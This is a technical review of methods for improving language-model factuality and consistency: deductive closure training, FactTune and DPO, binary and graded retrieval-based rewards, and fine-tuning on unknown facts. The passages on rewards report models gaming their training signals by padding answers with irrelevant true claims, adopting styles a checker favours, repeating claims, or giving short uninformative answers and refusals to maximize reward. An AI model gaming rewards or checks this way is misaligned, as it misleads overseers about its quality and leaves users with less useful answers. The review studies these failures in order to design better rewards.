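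Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't harm fluency, but perplexity rose from 52.3 to 62.2, or about 19%. This is much less than the rise after ordinary fine-tuning, though not negligible. They also report a perplexity of 78.22 for Llama 3.1 8B both before and after training. Perplexity is unlikely to stay exactly the same when the weights change, so the second figure may be a copy of the first.

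### New entities and a new dataset

The BeliefBank tests cover new entities but familiar properties. After learning that an albatross can fly because it is a bird, a model may apply the same rule to a cockerel. Calanzone and colleagues think this works because the training and test entities are similar, and they find that Macaw's internal representations of them are highly similar.

A second test measured whether a model applies the properties of a class to its members. Llama 2 7B was trained on 1,227 rules about six classes from ConceptNet (human, dog, cat, mammal, car and boat) and tested on 432 narrower types, using facts that each type shares with its class. Training raised F1 from 21 to 72, while the untrained model scored 47 when given two worked examples in the prompt. Implication consistency rose from 63% to 80% and negation consistency from 26% to 42%, but reverse implication fell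 from 84% to 59%. The model had learned many properties of the new types, but not what follows when those properties are absent.

EntailmentBank, a new dataset, takes the models further from their training data. It contains chains of science statements, such as:

- Melting is a kind of phase change.
- The ice melts.
- Therefore, the ice undergoes a phase change.
- Phase changes do not change mass.
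- Therefore, the mass of the ice will not change.

The model trained on BeliefBank implications gave answers consistent with 98% of the steps in these chains at every length tested. Llama 2 7B without this training was consistent with 87% of the steps in the shortest chains and 63% in the longest.

EntailmentBank provides little evidence that logical consistency carries over to a new dataset, because every statement in the test is true. A model that accepts every statement can't break an implication, and the trained model accepted almost all of them. Out of 2,635 statements, it answered "yes" to 2,557, "no" to none, and gave an invalid reply to the rest. When the answer words were "true" and "false", it chose "true" 93% of the time. The untrained model's score isn't a reliable baseline either, since more than half of its replies in the yes-or-no format were invalid. The model trained on both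 types of rule did use both answers, but it obeyed about 69% of the steps at every chain length, which is worse than the untrained model on short chains and better on long ones.

### Letting the model write the implications

BeliefBank's rules work for animals and plants because "bird" and "animal" recur across many entities. News or biography rarely has such rules ready-made. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) have the model write out what each statement implies instead. A deductive closure is a set of statements together with everything that follows from them. The method, tested on Llama 2 7B, has four steps:

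1. Start from seed statements, which can come from a trusted source or from the model itself.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that each seed implies and others that contradict it. An optional double-check asks the model whether each relation really holds, and drops the statement if it doesn't.
3. Have the model estimate the probability that each statement is true, then choose the most probable set of truth values in which nothing conflicts.
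4. Fine-tune the model on the statements judged true. For tasks that involve checking claims, also train it to label the rejected statements as false.

The third step can reject a seed even if the model gives it a probability above 0.5. Suppose the model gives the seed "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" a probability of 0.6, the implied statement "Japan had no emperor after Meiji" a probability of 0.2, and the contradicting statement "Meiji's son succeeded him as emperor" a probability of 0.7. If the seed is true, the implied statement must be true and the contradicting one false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the other two can take their most probable values, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. The second probability is higher, so the method rejects the seed.

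When the seed comes from a trusted source, the software fixes it as true. It then counts every generated implication as true and every contradiction as false, regardless of the probability the model gives them. The source supports only the seed, and the model alone determines which statements are treated as following from it.

### Checking claims, with and without a trusted source

Akyürek and colleagues first used CREAK, a collection of true and false claims about people, places and things. The ± figures show the variation over three runs.

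| Training | Trusted claims | Generated statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | – | – | 71.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20 | – | 77.2% ± 5.4 |
| Closure training from trusted claims | 20 | 40 | 80.6% ± 3.1 |
| Same, with double-check | 20 | 14 | 81.7% ± 1.9 |
| The model's own seed claims only | – | 93 | 80.0% ± 4.6 |
| Closure training from its own claims | – | 586 | 83.5% ± 3.0 |
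| Same, without choosing a compatible set | – | 586 | 77.5% ± 2.8 |
| Closure training from both sources | 20 | 586 | 84.9% ± 0.9 |

With a trusted source, adding the implications and contradictions raised the score by 3.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning, which is within the variation between runs. The version without a source scored higher, but it had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't show that a trusted source is unnecessary.

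Without an external source, the full method raised accuracy by 11.8 points, but training only on the seed claims the model already considered likely, with no logical inference, raised it by 8.3. CREAK also has pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The model called both claims true in 34.4% of these pairs before training, 20.4% after training on seed claims alone, and 19.2% after the full method, while accuracy rose from 63.2% to 72.2% and 73.0%. As with BERT and ParaRel, a large part of the benefit may come from the model getting used to the task.

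Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simple version of the method can improve a model without outside information if two conditions hold. The seed answers must be right with a probability of at least p*, and seeing a correct seed answer must multiply the model's chance of answering a related question correctly by at least 1/p* on average. Suppose p* is 0.8 and the model answers a question correctly half the time. A correct seed must then raise that chance to at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Training teaches the model to answer as it would after seeing a seed, so its new chance is at least 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, even if it is always wrong after a bad seed. This equals its original chance, so the model improves if correct seeds help by more than the minimum. The proof doesn't cover how often real questions meet the conditions, or the step that chooses a compatible set.

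Choosing the most probable compatible set of statements also fails to catch errors that are consistent with each other. If the model gives a false seed statement and everything that follows from it a probability of 0.8, and each contradicting statement 0.2, the chosen set keeps the seed and everything that follows from it. The method can correct a belief that conflicts with the model's other beliefs, but not a consistent misconception, much as training by majority vote doesn't correct a wrong majority answer.

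### Adding new facts

The second set of tests concerns updating a model. After learning that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as prime minister, a model should also change its answer about the prime minister's wife. The MQuAKE benchmark tests this with mostly invented changes and questions that take several steps to answer. Akyürek and colleagues had the model write direct implications of the new fact, and also list related facts and combine them with the new one. MeLLo, an earlier method, doesn't change the model's weights and instead looks up the new facts in an external memory.

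| Method | 10 new facts | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Closure training, direct implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Closure training, combined with related facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Closure training, both kinds | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts almost never taught the model their consequences. Training on written-out consequences as well helped considerably, but even the best version answered only about 15% of questions correctly after 1,000 changes. The scores for ten facts are less certain because each run has only 30 questions, three per fact. The test measures only whether the model learned the changes, so it would miss any harm elsewhere, which training on unfamiliar facts can cause.

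The gains are easier to explain on the "Reversal Curse" benchmark, where a model is trained on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" and then asked for Karen Lawrence's child. Models answered 2.2% of these reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after closure training, but accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. Gains were smaller for descriptions of people. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 3.7% to 10.7% when the training statements went from person to description, and from 3.0% to 15.7% when they went from description to person.

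While generating implications, the model wrote the reversed form of 22% of the statements about parents but only 6% of those that went from a person to a description. Closure training seems to work here partly by adding the missing reversals to the training data, so it depends on whether the model generates them.

### When the generated implications are wrong

Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 implications and contradictions that the model had generated from trusted CREAK claims and found that 74 were valid. The double-check kept 33, of which 27 were valid. This raised the valid share from 74% to 82%, but it removed 47 valid statements along with 20 invalid ones.

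The damage from invalid statements depends on how many reach the training data. In the version without a trusted source, training on everything the model had generated, rather than a compatible subset, lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 77.5%. Training on seed claims alone gave 80.0%, so adding unfiltered implications appears to have reduced accuracy.

A larger experiment gave a similar result. The model wrote facts related to each of CREAK's 1,371 test claims without seeing the claims' labels, and training on these facts gave 84.5% accuracy. Adding unchecked implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3%, while adding only the double-checked ones raised it to 85.5%. A version that used the generated statements to correct answers when each question was asked, much like ConCoRD, reached 77.7%.

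Generated implications were least reliable for the invented changes in MQuAKE. Only 30% of the direct implications and 36% of those combined with related facts strictly followed from the new fact. Most of the rest were only plausible. For example, given the statement that Chauncey Billups, an American basketball player, is associated with the Finnish sport of pesäpallo, the model generated the implication that he was born in Finland. Guesses like this may help on MQuAKE, where the questions often depend on such connections, but fine-tuning trains the model on them as facts. For a real update, someone would need to check them against a source.

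## Rewarding claims that a reference text supports

In Akyürek and colleagues' method, a trusted source supports only the starting statements. Other methods check everything the model writes during training against a reference text and reward the answers that the text best supports.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, introduced an early method of this kind, called FactTune. Human checkers are too slow to provide the training signal, since a professional needs about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography. FactTune automates the checking:

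1. Llama-1 7B, an early Meta model, writes several answers to a prompt such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft", with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. The software computes each answer's FActScore, using GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and a smaller model to check them against Wikipedia.
3. The software compares every two answers to the same prompt and marks the one with the higher score as better. It drops ties.
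4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO.

Ten biographies of one person make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set provide up to 13,320 pairs. The medical training set has six questions about each of 150 conditions and six answers per question, which gives up to 13,500 pairs. Nobody writes a correct answer at any stage. If one biography is 60% right and another is 50% right, the model learns to prefer the first, including its false claims.

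### The DPO loss

For a prompt x with a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − β · log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the copy.

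Before training, the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The expression in brackets becomes 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss falls by just as much if the better answer stays as likely and the worse one becomes a quarter as likely. DPO can therefore lower the loss by making worse answers rarer without making better ones more common. It also doesn't account for how far apart the two scores are, so a pair scored 60% and 50% counts as much as one scored 90% and 30%.

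### Results on new people and conditions

The tests covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training sets. The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer. The supervised models trained on all the sampled answers, good and bad, and were the starting point for DPO. Llama-2 Chat is Meta's chat version, which had already had preference training.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Share correct | Medical: correct | Wrong | Share correct |
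|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B, supervised | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8% | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0% |
| + FactTune, Wikipedia | 14.81 | 3.75 | 81.2% | 10.88 | 4.50 | 70.7% |
| + FactTune, self-agreement | 10.59 | 2.94 | 78.3% | 12.31 | 6.88 | 64.2% |
| Llama-2 7B, supervised | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| + FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| + FactTune, self-agreement | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
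| Llama-2 7B Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| + FactTune, Wikipedia | 19.94 | 4.06 | 83.1% | 9.38 | 5.25 | 68.2% |

After fine-tuning with Wikipedia as the reference, Llama-2's biographies had about five more correct claims and about three fewer wrong ones. Its medical answers had half as many wrong claims and slightly more correct ones. The model did not merely learn to write less, since that would have reduced the number of correct claims too.

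The gains were smaller for Llama-2 Chat. Wrong claims in its biographies fell by about a third, but those in its medical answers barely changed. Tian and colleagues report error rates 58% and 40% below Llama-2 Chat's on the two tasks, but those figures are for the FactTune model built from the supervised Llama-2. That model also wrote fewer correct biography claims than Llama-2 Chat (17.06 against 19.03).

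A model trained on an automatic score might learn to exploit the score's mistakes. To check for this, the researchers hired people to count the facts and errors in Llama-1's answers by checking them against the relevant Wikipedia article. By their count, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about as much as the automatic score (66.9% to 92.1%). For medical answers, the human figure rose from 66.2% to 83.8% and the automatic one from 53.4% to 80.6%. The improvement was therefore real, but the automatic score overstated it by about ten points on medical questions. The people used the same source as the training, so their count can't reveal errors in Wikipedia itself.

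FactTune also made the models' sentences simpler and more direct, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. GPT-4 judged the FactTune model less conversational than the supervised model in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2.

### Replacing Wikipedia with self-agreement

Wikipedia doesn't cover every subject, so Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims without it. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers. The question has to be precise. For example, the method asks which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could get "cello" or "basketball".

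If 14 of the 20 answers are "cello", the claim's score is 0.7. The score would be the same if the biography had claimed that he plays the flute, because the method never compares the claim with the largest group of answers. The score measures how consistently the model answers a question, which only indirectly measures whether the claim is right. A misconception that the model repeats every time gets a score of 1, and Tan and colleagues found that sampling can't detect this kind of error.

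The method still removed most of the wrong claims from biographies, but it also removed some correct ones, about three per biography for Llama-1 and about one for Llama-2. In the medical results, Llama-2 made fewer errors, while Llama-1 made slightly more errors but also more correct claims. Using Wikipedia gave a higher share of correct claims in all four comparisons.

### Outside the trained domain

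Tian and colleagues trained and tested within the same domain, biographies or medicine. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), Yuan, Chen and colleagues used nearly the same method to train two chat models, each on about 2,700 pairs of biographies, then tested them on other tasks. In the DPO results below, the first two rows give the share of supported claims, and the last two give accuracy.

| Test | Llama-2 7B Chat | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
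|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1% → 87.4% | 86.4% → 91.9% |
| Open-ended questions on many topics | 60.4% → 62.4% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| Short factual questions | 68.1% → 65.1% | 74.3% → 70.2% |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0% → 36.2% | 82.9% → 56.0% |

Longer answers on other topics improved by two or three points, about half as much as biographies did. Short answers got worse. Training on biographies made Llama-2 much better and Llama-3 much worse at questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his was the 1921 prize.

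Yuan and colleagues argue that the training hardly affects behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. They compared the words Llama-2 chose before and after training, and found almost three times as many changes in biographies as in open-ended answers. That may explain the small gains on open-ended questions, but a model whose accuracy falls by 27 points has clearly changed its behaviour. They also added training pairs about single claims that the model sometimes called true and sometimes false. With DPO, this raised Llama-3's accuracy to 77.3% on the short questions and 67.3% on the false premises, still well below the untrained model's 82.9%.

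Other work suggests that the choice of preference data matters. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), ordinary DPO lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions from 50.0% to 47.2%, while a version that accounted for factual correctness raised it to 58.5%. Neither version used TruthfulQA for training.

### Preference pairs that reward short answers

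Removing false statements from an answer usually makes it shorter, so the preferred answer in a training pair tends to be the shorter one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that, because of this difference, DPO can teach a model to write much shorter answers. Ordinary preference data often favours long, detailed answers. *FLAME* (2024) found that methods like FactTune made models more factual but worse at following instructions, and that training on factuality pairs and ordinary preference pairs together improved both.

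Another weakness is that DPO treats each answer as a whole, although a better answer can contain false claims and a worse one can contain true claims. *Mask-DPO* (2025) trains on smaller parts of an answer. On questions from the trained domain, it reports a score of 77.5% on one automatic measure of factuality, against 56.8% for FactTune. On FActScore, the scores were 25.6% and 22.7%, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure.

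### A reward of one or zero

FactTune collects its answers once, before DPO begins. Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes, so it can correct errors that appear later. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, combine it with a deliberately crude score, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward:

1. Before training, they select prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, where the recorded reply contains checkable facts.
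2. They search Google using that reply and save up to ten web pages per prompt. They drop prompts with fewer than three pages.
3. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages. The answer scores 0 if the larger model finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.
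5. The model trains on these scores with GRPO and a KL penalty, as in Con-RAG.

An answer scores 1 if it doesn't contradict the saved passages, even if they don't support it. An answer with a false claim that the passages don't mention can therefore score 1, and so can "I don't know". As with Con-RAG, the model learns nothing from a prompt if all eight answers score the same. If two of the eight are free of contradictions, those two get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58.

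The usual alternative is a graded score, such as the share of claims that the evidence supports. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and eight are right, so it scores 0.8. If the model adds ten obvious truths, the score rises to 0.9 (18 of 20), though both errors remain. Under the binary reward, the padded answer still scores 0, and the model can gain only by removing the errors.

A graded score also makes GRPO sensitive to small checking errors. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, so two answers that score 0.80 and 0.82 get the same advantages, −1 and +1, as two that score 0.20 and 0.90. If the small difference arose because the checker scores a certain style higher, the model learns that style. The binary reward gives both answers 0, so the difference has no effect.

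Chen and colleagues tried three intermediate rewards. One gave a 1 whenever at least half the claims had support, one was the share of claims without a contradiction, and one was a score from 0 to 10 from the same checker. All three lowered the quality of the model's general answers. The models raised the share of uncontradicted claims by writing true but less relevant statements, and raised the 0-to-10 score by adopting styles that the checker rated higher. The first reward was binary, so a binary score isn't enough by itself. The binary reward that worked judged the answer as a whole and gave a 0 if the checker found any error.

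### Error rates and general skills

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, and all results given here are for the larger one. The table gives the share of claims that are wrong for biographies and for WildHallucination, a set of prompts about people, places and other things. For PopQA and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gives the share of questions answered wrongly when the prompt permits "I don't know". AlpacaEval gives the model general requests and measures how often a judge prefers its answers. The last column averages the AlpacaEval score with those of nine other tests of general skills.

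| Training | Biographies, wrong | WildHallucination, wrong | PopQA, wrong | GPQA, wrong | AlpacaEval | General skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised, most factual answer | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Graded reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
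| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Reinforcement learning with either a binary or a graded reward reduced errors far more than supervised training or DPO did. On WildHallucination the two rewards led to almost the same error rate, but the graded reward lowered the AlpacaEval score much more. The smaller model showed a similar pattern. With the binary reward, its average error rate on the two long-answer tests fell from 66.2% to 37.7%, while its general-skills score fell only from 58.7 to 58.2. The graded reward lowered the error rate only to 46.9%.

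The comparison of general skills is uneven. Chen and colleagues stopped training when any general benchmark dropped by more than 10%, then reported results on those same benchmarks, which favours runs that happened to do well on them. They also stopped the graded runs at about 1,000 steps, half as many as usual. With longer training, the graded reward might have reduced errors further but weakened general skills even more.

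The graded baseline may also have been weaker than the original reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *Only Say What You Know* that the original adds a bonus for the number of supported claims and another for relevance. Chen and colleagues don't mention either bonus when they describe their setup. One fault they found in the graded reward was that models added true but irrelevant claims, which a bonus for relevance should discourage.

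### What the model leaves out

After training with the binary reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0. The average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong.

The same is true of most of its refusals. On PopQA, the trained model declined 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that wrong answers fell by 44 points and right ones by only about two, from 20.4% to 18.0% of all questions. On GPQA, wrong answers fell by 22 points and right ones by about five. (The paper's summary reports 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.)

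Training changed which answers the model gave and which it withheld, but the model doesn't seem to have learned or forgotten many facts. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA, compared with 20.2% before training, and 48.8% on GPQA, compared with 48.2%.

The binary reward discourages padding, but it gives a refusal a score of 1, so only the KL penalty keeps the model from refusing everything. Chen and colleagues found that with a penalty of 0.001, the model maximized its reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, while a penalty of 0.003 prevented this. How much the model still tells the user therefore depends on the strength of the penalty. The right strength also varies, because the main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without this problem.

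The benchmarks in these experiments include only one wording of each question, so they measure agreement with a source but not consistency. A model that has learned to decline when unsure could still answer one wording of a question and decline another.

### A weaker result in a second test

Luo and colleagues reran both rewards as baselines for their own method. Their score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims. If S of an answer's A claims are supported and a good answer should contain K supported claims, the score is 2S / (A + K), as long as S does not exceed K. The table gives averages over five sets of long-answer questions, as percentages.

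| Model | Untrained | Graded reward | Binary reward | Luo and colleagues' supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Neither reward helped the two smaller Qwen models, which Chen and colleagues had improved greatly. Luo and colleagues used a different score, but that can't fully explain the discrepancy. With Chen and colleagues' claim counts for biographies, and K set to 10 for illustration, that score would rise from about 44% to 73%. Luo and colleagues measured 39.9% before training and 40.1% after. They may have tuned the baselines less carefully than their own method, or used different training prompts, but the large gains from the binary reward clearly depend on conditions that nobody has yet identified. The binary and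 graded rewards also ended within a point of each other on every model.

Luo and colleagues use a search engine to check each step of a model's written reasoning. They label each step reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the final answer so that it rests only on the reliable steps. They then train the model by supervised fine-tuning to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. The full method, which for the smaller models includes further training by a larger one, shortened the Qwen models' final answers by 56% to 63%.

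### Requiring support for every claim

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition, giving a long answer a reward of 1 only if the reference text supports every claim in it. A claim the text doesn't mention therefore lowers the reward as much as one it contradicts. They also subtract up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for a thin answer. The team, from Peking University and Xiaomi, trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's own MiMo-7B.

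Some of the long training questions came with a web document of about 8,000 to 20,000 tokens. Others came from TriviaQA. The researchers kept the TriviaQA questions that MiMo answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, then used a language model to broaden them. For example, a question about who won the 2008 Wimbledon final might become a request to introduce Rafael Nadal. The checker had access to the source documents for these questions, but the model in training did not.

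Short answers are scored on a different scale: 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply in the wrong format. A model that maximized this reward would guess whenever it had more than a 10% chance of being right. Under Chen and colleagues' binary reward, by contrast, a refusal earns as much as a right answer.

Short-answer errors still fell sharply. Qwen's wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped from 65.9% to 28.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, which wasn't in the training data, wrong answers dropped from 70.6% to 13.0%, but right answers fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Training made Qwen more cautious on both datasets but increased its right answers only on TriviaQA. Scores on competition maths, which was unrelated to the training, rose for MiMo but stayed level or fell for Qwen.

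For long answers, the claims per answer in this table are the average number of claims multiplied by the share that are correct. In these runs, the model summarized its reasoning, and the checker examined the summary.

| Model and test | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Answers with no wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 5.0% → 44.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 38.0% → 73.0% |
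| MiMo 7B, biographies | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 | 1.0% → 10.0% |
| MiMo 7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 | 32.0% → 51.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the models already got at least 85% of their claims right on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions on many topics. Fine-tuning removed about two wrong claims per answer from Qwen's responses, but also six correct ones. On biographies, where most claims were wrong to begin with, Qwen lost no correct claims. The loss of correct claims per error removed is therefore greatest where the model was already reliable.

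The last column makes the trained models look better than they are, because an answer with no claims counts as having no wrong claims. The trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography prompts, and these refusals could account for roughly two thirds of the 44.2%.

Refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues put an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts for unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without the instruction, it recognized none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Chen and colleagues included a similar instruction in their short-answer tests, so their refusal rates may not hold for users who ask a question without one.

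Wang and colleagues also compared their binary reward with a graded one based on the share of supported claims. The graded reward led to a slightly higher share of correct claims but made little difference to the share of fully correct answers. Together with the results of Luo and colleagues, this suggests that a binary reward is useful more for protecting other skills and saving computation than for removing errors. Chen and colleagues trained two to four times as fast when they checked a whole answer in one pass instead of claim by claim.

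### Paying the model for detail

Answers get shorter because of how the reward is calculated. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, a bare answer that is certainly right earns 0.8, while a detailed one earns 1 if every claim is right and 0 if any is wrong. Adding detail raises the expected reward only if the chance of getting all of it right is above 80%. Five extra claims that are each 95% likely to be right have a 77% chance of all being right, so leaving them out gives the model a higher expected reward.

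Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. Rewarding answers that made as many claims as the original model's made them longer, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests. Having a judge pick the more informative of the old and new answers didn't lengthen them, probably because the judge chose short accurate answers over long ones full of errors.

Counting claims also encourages repetition. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a developer's report on a medical model, warns that a penalty based on the share of false claims is open to reward hacking in long answers. If three of ten claims are false, the model can halve that share by restating true claims until there are twenty. Baichuan's version weights claims by how much meaning they carry, so redundant ones count for less. It also adjusts the strength of the factual penalty according to how well the answer does its medical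 task.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewards answers for covering particular information rather than for their length. For each training question, the method lists what a good answer should contain, based on the question and on a reference document if there is one. A model can't satisfy this list by repeating itself or making vague true statements, but the reward depends on the quality of the list, and each question needs its own.

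## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The most direct way to make a model agree with a fact database is to turn the entries into questions and fine-tune the model on the answers. FactTune and similar methods instead score answers the model wrote itself, so the training text rarely goes far beyond what it could already produce. But a database contains many facts the model has never learned, and training on those can make it less accurate on facts it had already learned.

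### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this harm in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata. Before fine-tuning, they collected 170 answers to each question. They used ten prompts, each with four different worked examples, and took the most probable answer and 16 random samples from each prompt. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

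| Category | Answers before training | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer right under all ten prompts | Founder of Science of Mind (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer right under some prompts | Capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only some random samples right | Scott McGrew's work (journalist) | 17% |
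| Unknown | Never right | Location of Benedict (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The Unknown label seems reliable. Even after fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

Each training set had 6,142 questions about 12 relations, and the share of Unknown facts varied between sets. The training and test sets shared no subjects or answers, so the model could only answer test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. A fall in test accuracy therefore means the model stopped giving answers it could give before.

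### What happens as the model learns new facts

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the Unknown facts from the training set barely changed accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the training set, and its accuracy on held-out questions was lower than at the peak.

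A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown facts the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half costs 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. The measured accuracy for this set fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category at a time. Each cell gives test accuracy at the peak and after 50 passes.

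| Training facts | All test facts | HighlyKnown test facts | MaybeKnown test facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% | 60.1% → 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% | 69.9% → 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% | 59.2% → 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% | 52.9% → 36.6% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% | 67.6% → 61.7% |

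After long training on Unknown facts alone, the model answered incorrectly on more than 40% of the facts it had known best. The best training set was MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalls inconsistently, and training on some of them helped it recall others. However, the ten prompts differed only in their worked examples, and each relation had a single question template, so the study doesn't show whether the gain would appear across paraphrases.

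Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven relations that were not in the training set. On the trained relations, it fell by up to 14 points.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but later work found the same effect in others. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. For the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown ones. When they trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

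The effect of new facts also depends on how they are distributed. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a model about invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which every fact about one of these attributes was new to the model. Accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model already knew about. The same number of new facts reduced accuracy less when the training set also contained known facts about that attribute.

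### True but little-known facts

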